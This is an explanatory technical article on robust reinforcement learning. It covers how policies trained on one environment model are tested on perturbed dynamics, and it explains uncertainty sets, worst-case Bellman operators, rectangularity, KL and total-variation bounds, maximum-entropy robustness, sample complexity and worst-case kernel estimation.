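# Testing Robust Policies on Perturbed Dynamics

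## Training on one model of an environment and testing on changed versions

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect reward. It learns a policy, a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent may face. Researchers normally assume that the environment will be the same in use as in training, and *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) points out that this leaves it unclear how a policy will perform under even small changes. Robust reinforcement learning deals with such changes. A survey, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022), defines robustness as the ability to cope with variation or uncertainty in the environment. Engineers often train a robot's policy in a simulator, for example, because real trials are expensive. The simulator only approximates the physics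 of the real robot, so the policy performs worse on the robot than in the simulator.

Experimenters can imitate this situation without a robot. They train a policy on one model of an environment, freeze it, and run it on changed versions of that environment to see how much its performance drops.

### The cart and the pole

A standard test problem is a cart on a track with a pole hinged to its top. A controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole from falling over.

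A Markov decision process describes such a problem formally. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition kernel. For the cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The actions are the two pushes, and the reward is 1 for every time step in which the pole stays up. The transition kernel, or dynamics, $P(s' \mid s, a)$, gives the probability of each next state $s'$ given the current state $s$ and action $a$. In the plain version of the problem, the laws of mechanics determine the next state exactly, so the kernel assigns it probability 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones.

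A policy $\pi$ gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. Its return is the total reward it collects on average:

$$J_P^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{\pi,P}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, just below 1 in most experiments, makes later rewards count for less. Experimenters often omit it when testing and report undiscounted total rewards. The subscript $P$ is needed because the same policy has a different return under each kernel.

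Wang, Gadot and colleagues (2024), in *Bring Your Own (Non-Robust) Algorithm to Solve Robust MDPs*, trained policies with a pole length of 0.5 and tested them at lengths from 0.25 to 5.0. The four numbers of the state don't include pole length, so the policy can't observe the change directly. In a given state it pushes just as it did before, but the pole moves differently.

### Worst cases

The data-generating model is the dynamics that produced the training samples. Robust methods define an uncertainty set, $\mathcal{P}$, centred on a nominal model. This set contains the transition kernels under which the policy should still perform well.

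In a simulator, the nominal model and the data-generating model are usually the same, but they differ when the agent has to estimate the dynamics. In *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, Bossens (2023) first took random actions in the data-generating model and estimated a nominal model from the recorded transitions. The uncertainty set contained every transition kernel within a certain distance of that estimate. The distance shrank with more visits to a state-action pair, and Bossens chose it so that the set would contain the true dynamics with 90% confidence. An uncertainty set can also be a short list, such as the three pole lengths used for the cart and pole in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2019).

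For a given policy, the worst-case kernel is the member of the set under which its return is lowest, and that lowest return is its robust return. The robust problem is to find the policy with the highest robust return, a maximum over policies of a minimum over kernels:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \min_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; J_P^{\pi}$$

The invented figures below show how this affects which policy is chosen. The set has three pole lengths, and each entry is the number of steps a policy keeps the pole up.

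| Policy | Length 0.5 (nominal) | Length 1.0 | Length 2.0 | Average | Robust return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 200 | 50 | 250 | 50 |
| B | 460 | 440 | 150 | 350 | 150 |
| C | 300 | 260 | 280 | 280 | 260 |

Policy A is best on the nominal pole, B is best on average, and C has the highest robust return. The worst-case kernel also depends on the policy. It is the longest pole for A and B and the middle one for C, so training "on the worst case" rarely means training on one fixed model. The algorithm in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) starts from the nominal kernel, improves the policy against it, changes the kernel within the uncertainty set to make it harder for the new policy, and repeats.

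Nobody can fill in such a table for more than a handful of kernels, so the theory computes the minimum through robust Bellman equations, which take it one state at a time. Allowing for even a small change in the dynamics can change which policy is preferred. *Policy Learning for Robust Markov Decision Process with a Mismatched Generative Model* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) constructs a two-step problem in which one action is always best under the training dynamics. The robust policy starts with the other action once certain transition probabilities can rise by more than 0.02 in testing.

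### The protocol

Bossens describes his experiments as having three phases: estimating a model, training, and testing. When no model needs to be estimated, only training and testing remain.

1. The experimenter chooses a training model. This is either the nominal model or an estimate of the worst-case kernel, which researchers construct in several ways.
2. The agent trains on it. For the cart and pole, Wang and colleagues allowed 50,000 time steps with one standard learning algorithm (Double DQN) and 100,000 with another (PPO).
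3. The experimenter freezes the policy, so that nothing that happens in the tests can alter it. Bossens also removed the randomness from his policies at this point and had them take their preferred action every time.
4. The experimenter perturbs the data-generating model, often by moving one parameter in steps. The parameter need not be physical. In an inventory task Bossens varied the mean and spread of customer demand.
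5. The frozen policy runs on each perturbed test model for many episodes. Wang and colleagues averaged over 30 episodes per test model. They also repeated the whole experiment, training included, with 40 random seeds for Double DQN and 20 for PPO, since two training runs of one algorithm can produce quite different policies.
6. The experimenter plots return against the size of the perturbation, with one curve for each training method.

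When return is plotted against perturbation size, a policy's return at zero perturbation, the slope of its curve, and the point where it crosses another policy's curve all matter. *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction* (2025) reports such a plot for a small artificial problem with five states. The non-robust policy's return dropped drastically as the perturbation grew, and every robust policy beat it beyond a perturbation of 0.6. Below 0.6, then, at least one robust policy did not. Whether a robust policy is the better choice depends on how likely perturbations of each size are, which the plot does not show.

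### The policies under comparison

The baseline is a policy trained in the ordinary way on the nominal model. Experimenters compare it with a policy trained on an estimated worst-case kernel, and often with one trained using domain randomization.

Domain randomization means training on dynamics drawn at random from a chosen range, so as to maximise the average return over that range. With $D$ for the distribution of the draws, the objective is

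$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{P \sim D}\left[J_P^{\pi}\right]$$

It would select policy B in the table above if the three lengths had equal weight. *Optimal Transport Perturbations for Safe Reinforcement Learning with Robustness Guarantees* (2023) notes that other researchers have called this approach "soft-robust" and that it needs a simulator whose parameters the experimenter can change.

That requirement makes comparisons a little uneven. Wang and colleagues trained a separate domain-randomization agent for each parameter they planned to test, varying that parameter during training. They trained their worst-case agent once, without varying any of those parameters. As they say, this gave domain randomization an advantage.

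*Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* has a more controlled design, in which all the agents acted in the nominal environment during training and differed only in how they learned from each step. The robust agent computed the value of the next state under each of three perturbed models and used the lowest, the soft-robust agent used the average, and the non-robust agent did not use these models. The tests used three other perturbations that none of the agents had trained on. To check whether the non-robust agent did poorly only because it had seen less data, the researchers gave it many more samples, and more varied ones, but it still did poorly.

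Some methods mix the approaches. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (2026) draws training samples from a uniform distribution over pole masses from 0.05 to 0.2 and pole lengths from 0.25 to 0.75, then uses an adversary to shift that distribution against the policy. The paper uses "nominal" for the whole distribution during training, but for the single point at the centre of these ranges during testing.

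### What zero perturbation means

Bossens describes the data-generating model as a "centroid" of the test models, and the other sweeps are arranged the same way. Zero on the horizontal axis represents the data-generating model, regardless of what the policy trained on.

An ordinary policy is trained in the unperturbed environment. A policy trained on a worst-case kernel has practised on harsher dynamics, so even the unperturbed environment is unfamiliar to it. Its nominal cost is how much less return it earns there than the ordinary policy. In the invented table, this is 40 steps for B and 200 for C. When Wang and colleagues trained policies to make a simulated two-legged walker run, their worst-case policy earned less than the ordinary policy under the nominal dynamics and more under perturbed ones.

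Robust training can also improve performance on the unperturbed nominal model, a result that *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* reports as a surprise. No policy can beat the optimal one on that model, so ordinary training probably stopped short of it and robust training got closer.

Results at zero perturbation can be hard to interpret if the algorithms were trained on different models. In Bossens's experiments, the non-robust algorithms trained on the data-generating model itself, while the robust ones trained on a set of models around an estimate of it. Part of any gap at zero perturbation may therefore come from estimation error rather than worst-case training. The sweep also has to include zero perturbation. The range Wang and colleagues list for pole mass, 0.15 to 3.0, leaves out the nominal value of 0.1.

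The perturbed models may also lie outside the uncertainty set. Wang and colleagues derived their method for sets that limit the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. They acknowledge that realistic changes, such as a longer pole, do not fit that assumption. A good result in such a test is evidence that the policy generalises to models the robust return does not cover.

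### Two meanings of "policy evaluation"

In experimental sections, evaluating a policy means running it. In *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (2022), for example, the agent trains on a nominal model of a grid, where each move succeeds with probability 0.9, and interacts with a perturbed model "during evaluation".

In the theory, policy evaluation is a calculation. Given a policy and a kernel, it finds the value $v(s)$ of every state, meaning the return that the policy collects from that state onwards, by solving

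$$v^{\pi} = R^{\pi} + \gamma P^{\pi} v^{\pi}$$

where $R^{\pi}$ and $P^{\pi}$ are the rewards and transitions averaged over the policy's actions. For a small known model this is a set of linear equations with an exact solution. The robust version takes the worst kernel in the set. When Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, write that data come from the nominal kernel while policy evaluation concerns worst-case dynamics, they mean this calculation. It happens during training, and no policy runs on a changed environment.

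Running a policy estimates its return on the models tested, while robust evaluation gives its minimum return over the whole set of models. If all the test models belong to the set, the lowest return in a sweep is at least the robust return, apart from sampling error. For example, a sweep that tested policy C only at lengths 0.5 and 2.0 would find a lowest return of 280 and miss the return of 260 at a length in between.

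### Other kinds of change

The protocol changes only the transition kernel. Li and colleagues define the training and testing processes to have the same states, actions, rewards and number of steps. Giving the cart a new position to hold on the track would change the goal, and a policy could fail at that even if it still handled the physics correctly.

The survey *Robust Reinforcement Learning* sorts robust methods by what they disturb: the transition probabilities, external forces on the system, the agent's actions, or its observations. Disturbing forces or actions is closely related to changing the dynamics. For example, if another action $b$ replaces the policy's chosen action $a$ with probability $\alpha$, the result is the same as running the policy under a new kernel, $(1-\alpha)P(\cdot \mid s,a) + \alpha P(\cdot \mid s,b)$.

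A faulty angle sensor changes the observations the policy receives but not the motion of the pole, so it does not change the dynamics. Noise can affect either the observations or the dynamics. Wang and colleagues added random noise to the state of the cart and treated the result as the true next state, so their noise affected the subsequent motion and counts as part of the dynamics.

The policy must also stay frozen, and several kinds of experiment resemble the protocol but don't meet this condition. *Reliable Policy Iteration* (2025) halved or doubled gravity, cart mass or pole mass, but trained a new agent from scratch on each variant. This tests whether an algorithm's settings carry over to new physics, not whether a trained policy does. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds planning at test time to a pre-trained agent, so the score reflects both the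 policy and the planner. Its baseline, the unmodified policy tested under changed mass and friction, does fit the protocol.

A policy can also adapt while it runs. *Robust Policy Learning over Multiple Uncertainty Sets* (Xie, Sodhani and colleagues, 2022) discusses system identification, in which the agent infers from its first interactions how the environment has changed. This fails when the agent cannot identify the change quickly, and the paper's own method acts robustly with respect to whatever uncertainty remains. A policy can adapt even if its network weights stay fixed after training. If its input includes the last few seconds of motion, it can in effect estimate the length of the pole and adjust its pushes.

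## What theory guarantees when the dynamics change

The theory of robust Markov decision processes gives a lower bound on a policy's return that holds for every transition kernel in the uncertainty set. In a perturbed test, the bound is therefore guaranteed only if the test model belongs to that set. A problem with two actions is enough to show this.

### Fast and slow

A vehicle can drive fast or slow. Driving fast earns a reward of 1 per step, but with probability $p$ at each step the vehicle crashes and earns nothing from then on. Driving slow earns 0.8 per step and never leads to a crash. The discount factor is 0.9. A vehicle that always drives fast collects 1 and then, if it survives, faces the same situation again, so its value satisfies $v = 1 + 0.9(1-p)v$. This gives

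$$v_{\text{fast}} = \frac{1}{1 - 0.9(1-p)}, \qquad v_{\text{slow}} = \frac{0.8}{1-0.9} = 8.0$$

At the nominal crash probability of $p = 0.02$, fast is worth 8.47 and beats slow. At $p = 0.05$, fast is worth 6.90. The two are worth the same when $p$ is about 0.028.

If the uncertainty set allows any $p$ from 0 to 0.05 and doesn't change the slow action, the robust return is 6.90 for fast and 8.0 for slow. The robust policy therefore drives slow, which lowers its nominal return by 0.47.

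Now suppose the test road is icy in a way nobody expected, and driving slow leads to a crash with probability 0.03 per step. The value of driving slow falls to $0.8/(1-0.9\times 0.97) = 6.30$. Driving fast is worth at least 6.90 if its crash probability stays at or below 0.05, so the robust choice, driving slow, does worse. The value of 8.0 for driving slow was calculated correctly, but it covered only kernels in which driving slow never leads to a crash.

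### Computing the worst case one state at a time

In larger problems nobody can write the worst case down by hand. The robust Bellman operator computes it for a fixed policy $\pi$:

$$(T^{\pi}_{\mathcal{P}} v)(s) = \sum_{a} \pi(a \mid s)\Big[ R(s,a) + \gamma \min_{q \in \mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} q(s')\, v(s') \Big]$$

Here $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of next-state distributions that the uncertainty set allows after action $a$ in state $s$. The operator takes a guess $v$ at the value of every state and returns a new guess. If two guesses differ by at most $x$ in any state, their averages under each distribution differ by at most $x$, and so do the smallest averages. The operator multiplies the smallest average by $\gamma$, so the new guesses differ by at most $\gamma x$. Applying the operator repeatedly therefore converges to the same fixed point from any first guess. *Sample Complexity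 of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (Panaganti and Kalathil, 2022) uses a version that takes the best action instead of averaging over the policy's actions, and the fixed point of that version is the value of the best robust policy.

Starting from a guess of 0, the values for the policy that always drives fast are 1, 1.86, 2.59 and so on up to 6.90. The version that takes the best action chooses fast for the first seven rounds and slow from the eighth onwards. It chooses fast at first because the guess after $n$ rounds is the worst-case value with $n$ steps left to drive, and a vehicle with few steps left loses little by crashing.

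The inner minimum is often easy to compute. In *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, Suilen, Badings and colleagues describe a sorting method for sets that limit the total absolute change in the probabilities. For example, three next states might be worth 0, 5 and 10, with nominal probabilities of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. If the limit is 0.2, the method moves half of that, 0.1, from the best state's probability to the worst state's, which lowers the average value from 7.5 to 6.5.

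The fixed point $v$ of the robust operator is a lower bound on the policy's true value under any kernel $P$ in the set. Averages under $P$ are at least as high as the minimums in the robust operator, so applying the ordinary Bellman operator for $P$ to $v$ gives values no lower than $v$. Applying it repeatedly never lowers the values, and they converge to the policy's true value under $P$. If $P$ lies outside the set, its average in some state may be below the minimum, and then the first step of the argument fails. The policy may still do well under such a kernel, but the theory doesn't guarantee it.

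### Why the uncertainty must be independent across states

The operator takes a separate minimum for each state and action. For the result to be the return under some real member of the set, the separate minimisers must fit together into one kernel that also belongs to the set. They always do if the set is a product of separate sets:

$$\mathcal{P} = \prod_{(s,a)} \mathcal{P}_{s,a}$$

Researchers call this property $(s,a)$-rectangularity. It means that knowing the dynamics for one state-action pair gives no information about the dynamics for any other pair. A weaker form, $s$-rectangularity, requires independence between states but allows the dynamics under different actions in the same state to be related.

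A changed mass violates both. A heavier pole on the cart is heavier in every state, so the kernels for a range of pole masses form a one-parameter curve. No kernel on that curve makes the pole heavy when it leans left and light when it leans right, but any rectangular set that contains the curve also contains these impossible combinations.

The vehicle example shows how loose a rectangular bound can be. Suppose the road alternates between downhill and uphill steps, and the vehicle always drives fast. With a heavy load the crash probability is 0.05 downhill and 0.01 uphill, and with a light load it is 0.01 downhill and 0.05 uphill. Starting downhill, the return is 7.79 with the heavy load and 7.94 with the light one. The adversary in a rectangular set can choose the heavy load for each descent and the light load for each climb, which lowers the return to 6.90. This is a valid lower bound for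 both real loads, but it is 0.89 below the heavy-load return. Such a loose bound can also lead to the wrong decision. If driving slowly earned 0.75 per step without crashing, it would be worth 7.5, so a policy optimised against the rectangular set would drive slowly and do worse than fast driving under either load.

Keeping the link between states makes the uncertainty set accurate, but the Bellman recursion no longer holds. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) gives an example in which one unknown parameter affects the transitions out of two states, and the parameter value that hurts the agent in one state helps it in the other. If the agent is certain to start in the second state, it should always take the first action there, but if it is equally likely to start in either state, it should choose randomly between the two actions in the second state. The best choice in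 a state therefore depends on where the agent might have started, whereas a Bellman equation gives each state one best choice regardless of the start.

Computation also becomes harder. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites a 2013 theorem of Wiesemann and colleagues that even computing the worst-case value of a fixed policy is NP-hard for general non-rectangular sets with flat faces. This means that no known algorithm solves every case in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The survey by Suilen and colleagues lists the same task as solvable in polynomial time for convex rectangular sets of either kind.

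The hardness result has exceptions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) shows that it doesn't apply to non-rectangular sets that limit the overall size of the change with an $L_p$ norm, and develops evaluation algorithms for them. Evaluation is also easier when only one physical parameter varies, such as mass, at least in a small known model, because an experimenter can compute the return at closely spaced values and take the lowest. The hardness comes from having many linked parameters, since the number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

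### Adversaries that choose once and adversaries that choose at every step

Theorists describe the minimum over kernels as an adversary's choice. A static adversary chooses one kernel before the episode and keeps it throughout, while a dynamic adversary may choose again at every step, even when the agent returns to an earlier state. The perturbed tests in the protocol are static because each perturbation, such as a pole length of 1.0, stays fixed for the whole episode.

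For $(s,a)$-rectangular sets and policies without memory, Suilen and colleagues report that the best robust policy has the same value against either adversary. In the fast and slow problem, a dynamic adversary could vary the crash probability at each step, but 0.05 is always the worst value for the policy, so varying it does no further harm.

Memory matters when the states are linked. In another example from Grand-Clément, one of two actions leads to a good state worth 1 and the other to a bad state worth 0, after which the agent returns to the start. The agent doesn't know which is which. The best policy without memory picks at random every time, and at a discount of 0.9 its guaranteed return is 2.37. A policy with memory picks at random once, sees where it ends up, and takes the good action from then on, for a return of 4.29. A dynamic adversary could swap the actions between visits and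 make the memory useless. A guarantee against a dynamic adversary may therefore be far too pessimistic for a policy that can work out its pole's length from recent motion.

*Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) applies similar reasoning to tasks scored by average reward over an infinite run. It shows that a learning algorithm whose total shortfall grows more slowly than time can be turned into an optimal robust policy, because the steps spent identifying the kernel are a vanishing share of the run.

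The worst case also depends on whether the adversary sees the agent's action before setting the probabilities. Suilen and colleagues describe a problem with two possible rewards, 50 and 100, and two actions whose probabilities are linked. An adversary that sees the action first can hold the expected reward down to 55, while one that must commit first can only hold it down to 75. A parameter sweep is closer to the second case, because pole mass doesn't change in response to the agent's last push.

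### How far the return can fall

The robust return is a lower bound on a policy's return under any kernel in one uncertainty set. Another bound applies to any two kernels and requires only the total variation distance between them, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities in two distributions. For fast driving with crash probabilities of 0.02 and 0.05, this distance is 0.03.

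Let $P$ and $Q$ be two kernels whose next-state distributions differ by at most $d$ in total variation in every state and under every action. Let rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$. Subtracting the two Bellman equations for one policy gives

$$v_P - v_Q = \gamma\,(P^{\pi} - Q^{\pi})\,v_P + \gamma\, Q^{\pi}(v_P - v_Q)$$

and solving for the difference gives

$$v_P - v_Q = \gamma\,(I - \gamma Q^{\pi})^{-1}(P^{\pi} - Q^{\pi})\,v_P$$

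Every value lies between 0 and $R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. Moving a probability of $d$ between states can therefore change the average next value by at most $d R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$. The inverse matrix adds up this error over all later steps, with discounting, and so multiplies it by at most $1/(1-\gamma)$. The result is

$$\lvert J_P^{\pi} - J_Q^{\pi} \rvert \le \frac{\gamma\, R_{\max}\, d}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

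For fast driving, the bound is $0.9 \times 0.03 / 0.01 = 2.7$, but the actual change is $8.47 - 6.90 = 1.58$. The exact formula for the change is $0.9 \times 0.03 \times 8.47 \times 6.90$, where 8.47 is the value lost in a crash and 6.90 is the discounted number of steps during which the vehicle could crash. The bound is larger because it replaces both numbers with their maximum of 10.

The bound can help fill the gaps in a sweep. If an experimenter computes the return of fast driving at crash probabilities 0.001 apart, every value in between is within 0.0005 of a tested one, so its return can be at most 0.045 lower than the return at that tested value. The bound quickly becomes less useful with less discounting. At a discount factor of 0.99 and the same distance of 0.03, it allows the return to fall by 297, although no policy can earn more than 100.

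A bound of this kind limits the damage, and Panaganti and Kalathil show that the damage can be large. They construct a problem with two kernels in which the best policy for the nominal kernel has a robust return $c/(1-\gamma)$ below the optimum, for some positive constant $c$. The largest possible gap between any two policies also grows as $1/(1-\gamma)$. Their example proves that such problems exist, though not that they are common. In the fast and slow problem, the gap is 1.10 out of a possible 10.

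### What a Kullback–Leibler set contains

Many robust methods define the set through the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the nominal distribution $\bar{P}_{s,a}$:

$$\mathcal{P}_{s,a} = \Big\{ q : \sum_{s'} q(s') \log \frac{q(s')}{\bar{P}_{s,a}(s')} \le \beta \Big\}$$

The radius $\beta$ has no obvious physical meaning, so it helps to work out which test models it admits. Suppose the nominal next state is a fixed prediction plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the test model moves the prediction by $\delta$ and leaves the noise alone, the divergence is $\delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. The test model is in the set if

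$$\lvert\delta\rvert \le \sigma\sqrt{2\beta}$$

A radius of 0.5 allows a shift of one standard deviation. With no shift, it allows the noise's standard deviation to shrink to 0.40 times or grow to 1.77 times its nominal value.

The permitted shift shrinks as the noise shrinks. With deterministic dynamics, the nominal distribution puts all its probability on one next state. Any $q$ that puts some probability elsewhere has infinite divergence, because the ratio inside the logarithm has a zero denominator. The set then contains only the nominal kernel, however large the radius. In a noiseless simulator, a longer pole leads to a slightly different next state, so the resulting dynamics lie outside every KL set.

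This affects how to read the experiments of Wang and colleagues, whose KL-based method resamples next states to favour the bad ones. Besides the noise on the cart's state, they added Gaussian noise to the walker's actions. Some of their tests changed the scale of the noise or shifted its mean, and the set can contain such changes if they are small enough. A shift of up to $\sigma\sqrt{2\beta}$ in the mean of the action noise stays inside the set, because the physics that turns actions into motion can't increase the divergence. They also tested longer poles and stiffer joints. A change like this shifts the next state by a different amount in each state, and the theorem covers it only if every shift is small compared with the noise.

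KL sets also exclude events that never happen under the nominal model. In Li and colleagues' two-step problem, the action in question never led to the dangerous state under the training dynamics. No KL set allows that transition, but a total-variation set of radius 0.02 allows it with probability up to 0.02.

Under total variation, two deterministic kernels with different next states are at the maximum distance of 1, whether the states are a millimetre or a metre apart. The Wasserstein distance avoids this problem because it measures how far probability has to move between states, so a small shift in the next state counts as a small change.

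When the perturbation is a simple probability, it is easy to check whether the test lies inside the uncertainty set. Panaganti and Kalathil trained policies for a gambling game with a coin that lands heads with probability 0.6. Their total-variation set had a radius of 0.4, so it contained all heads probabilities from 0.2 to 1. Their chi-square set, which limits squared differences relative to the nominal probabilities, had a radius of 0.2 and contained heads probabilities from about 0.38 to 0.82. Only the total-variation guarantee would cover a test with a heads probability of 0.3.

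### Robustness as regularisation

Regularisation means adding a term to the learning objective that discourages certain solutions. For some uncertainty sets it gives the same result as planning for the worst case. In the example with three next states, the adversary moved a probability of 0.1 from a state worth 10 to a state worth 0. More generally, with a total-variation radius of $\rho$, and if the best next state has at least that much probability to lose,

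$$\min_{q} \sum_{s'} q(s') v(s') = \sum_{s'} \bar{P}(s') v(s') - \rho\,\big(\max v - \min v\big)$$

The robust Bellman operator is then the ordinary one with a penalty for the spread between good and bad outcomes, so the learner doesn't need to search for the worst kernel. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* notes that many specific uncertainty sets have an equivalent form like this, which makes robust value iteration as efficient as the ordinary version.

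Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, a widely used form of regularisation, adds a bonus for the entropy, or randomness, of the policy's actions. Practitioners had noticed that the resulting policies cope well with disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove this in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*.

The analysis begins with changes to the reward. The maximum-entropy objective equals the policy's worst-case return over a certain set of reward functions. The worst of these is $r(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$, which gives less reward for an action the more likely the policy is to take it, so a policy that always takes the same action in a given state can lose the most reward. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) had already proved a converse, that for any collection of reward functions there is a single reward whose maximum-entropy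 policy is the robust one. That reward is the logarithm of the robust policy, so finding it requires solving the robust problem first.

For changes to the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine prove a lower bound. For an episode of $T$ steps with positive rewards,

$$\min_{\tilde{p} \in \tilde{\mathcal{P}}(\pi)} J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; \tilde{p}, r) \;\ge\; \exp\big( J_{\text{MaxEnt}}(\pi; p, \bar{r}) + \log T \big)$$

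$$\bar{r} = \tfrac{1}{T}\log r(s,a) + \mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$$

The left side is the worst-case score on the real reward $r$, including the entropy bonus, over a set of altered dynamics. The right side depends only on the training dynamics $p$ and a pessimistic reward $\bar{r}$. The term $\mathcal{H}[s' \mid s,a]$ is the entropy of the next state. Training on $\bar{r}$ therefore raises a lower bound on the agent's worst-case score on $r$. Most agents train on $r$ itself, so the guarantee they get applies to a different reward.

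The set of altered dynamics also differs from those above in that the adversary's budget is averaged over the states the policy visits, so the adversary can make large changes in a few places or small changes in many. The budget is at least the policy's total entropy over the episode, so a larger entropy bonus produces a larger set. In a one-dimensional example, the nominal noise has a standard deviation of 1, and the adversary raises it to $\sqrt{2}$ and shifts the mean by $b$. The set includes this change if $\tfrac{1}{2}b^2 + 5.65$ is no more than the budget. A budget of 10 allows a shift of up to 2.95, and a budget of 5 doesn't allow this kind of change for any $b$.

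Their experiments broadly fit the theory. In one, a simulated robot pushed a puck to a goal, and the experimenters moved the puck partway through the episode. Only the policy with the largest entropy bonus coped with the larger displacements. In another, a robot inserted a peg into a hole, and an optimiser searched for the worst place to move the hole. Both ordinary and maximum-entropy policies succeeded nearly every time when the move was small. Only the maximum-entropy policy succeeded at 1.5 and 2 centimetres, and neither succeeded at larger distances.

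The proof requires the dynamics to have finite entropy, which excludes noiseless physics with continuous states, much as a KL set does. Eysenbach and Levine say they don't know how their set relates to KL sets, and that maximum-entropy policies may not be robust over KL sets. Computing the pessimistic reward also requires knowing how random the dynamics are in each state, unless the randomness is the same everywhere.

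### Learning a robust policy from samples

The results so far assume that the nominal model is known. If a learner has to estimate it, we also need to know how many samples that requires. Panaganti and Kalathil assume a generative model, a simulator that samples a next state for any state and action the learner chooses. Their algorithm draws the same number of samples for every state-action pair, estimates the nominal kernel from the observed frequencies, builds the uncertainty set around that estimate, and applies the robust Bellman operator until the values converge.

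The table gives the order of the total number of samples that suffices to bring the policy's robust return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible with high probability. $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $\rho$ is the radius of the set.

| Uncertainty set | Samples |
|---|---|
| Total variation | $S^2 A \,/\, \big((1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2\big)$ |
| Chi-square | $\rho\, S^2 A \,/\, \big((1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2\big)$ |
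| KL | $S^2 A\, e^{1/(1-\gamma)} \,/\, \big(\rho^2 (1-\gamma)^4 \varepsilon^2\big)$ |
| None (ordinary learning) | $S A \,/\, \big((1-\gamma)^3 \varepsilon^2\big)$ |

With 100 states and a discount of 0.9, the total-variation bound is 1,000 times the ordinary one, ignoring constants. The bound for KL sets has a further exponential factor of about 22,000. These are upper bounds for one algorithm, and Panaganti and Kalathil say it is unclear whether the extra factors for total variation are unavoidable. But part of the difficulty is inherent to the problem. The minimum over a set of estimated averages is biased even when each estimate is unbiased, so the standard statistical tools don't apply directly.

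All these samples come from the nominal model, but the learner must be able to query any state. Li and colleagues tested several methods on their two-step problem, allowing each 20,000 interactions. Two robust methods that learned only from the states they reached failed under large perturbations because they never saw the dangerous state. The method that could query every state succeeded. For tasks of $H$ steps, it needs on the order of $(1+\lambda)^2 S^2 A H^4/\varepsilon^2$ samples, where $\lambda$ measures how much the set of allowed perturbations shifts when the estimate of the nominal kernel changes.

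More recent work studies how many samples it takes to estimate the worst-case value of a fixed policy. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) bounds this number for tasks scored by average reward. The usual convergence argument fails for these tasks because they have no discount factor to shrink errors at each step. The paper proves that the robust Bellman operator still shrinks the span of the error, which is the difference between its largest and smallest entries. The number of samples needed to reach error $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ up to logarithmic factors, so halving the error takes about four times as many samples, the same rate as for estimating an ordinary average. *Efficient Q-Learning and Actor-Critic Methods for Robust Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves a similar contraction for a fixed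 policy, provided that total-variation and Wasserstein sets have a small enough radius.

Both of these papers are about average reward. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reaches the $1/\varepsilon^2$ rate for continuous states, which physical systems have, both for evaluating a policy and for finding a near-optimal one. Its uncertainty set is rectangular and lies within the convex hull of some unknown generating kernels, so every member is a probability-weighted mixture of those kernels. These mixtures may not include systems with intermediate physical parameters. If the generating kernels were noiseless simulations of a light pole and a heavy pole, a mixture would move the pole sometimes like the light one and sometimes like the heavy one. A pole of medium mass would move to a point in between every time, which no mixture of the two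 does.

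## How the worst-case training model is built

For a small problem with known transition probabilities, a computer can find the worst-case kernel exactly. A simulated robot has too many states for that, and its simulator returns sampled next states without their probabilities. Robust methods for such problems therefore approximate the worst case while the policy trains. They differ in what they let the adversary change and in how much control over the simulator they need.

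### Reweighting the nominal kernel

Wang and colleagues call their method EWoK, because it estimates the worst kernel. It relies on a theorem about KL sets. For a fixed policy, the worst-case kernel in such a set is the nominal kernel multiplied by an exponential factor:

$$P^{\text{worst}}(s' \mid s,a) = \bar{P}(s' \mid s,a)\, \exp\left(-\frac{v(s') - \omega}{\kappa}\right)$$

Here $v(s')$ is the robust value of the next state, $\omega$ is a threshold and $\kappa$ is a temperature. States worth less than the threshold become more likely, and states worth more become less likely. A lower temperature strengthens both effects. The threshold and temperature have no closed form and can differ between state-action pairs. They are the values for which the new probabilities add up to 1 and their KL divergence from the nominal probabilities equals the radius $\beta$.

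The exponential arises because the adversary minimises the average next value within its KL budget. At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one state to another cannot lower the average further within the budget, so the logarithm of the ratio $P^{\text{worst}}/\bar{P}$ must decrease linearly with value.

In the fast and slow problem, the nominal crash probability of driving fast is 0.02. Suppose that surviving the step is worth 8, crashing is worth 0, and the temperature is 8. Surviving then has a weight of $e^{-1} = 0.368$ relative to crashing, and the new crash probability is

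$$\frac{0.02}{0.02 + 0.98 \times 0.368} = 0.053$$

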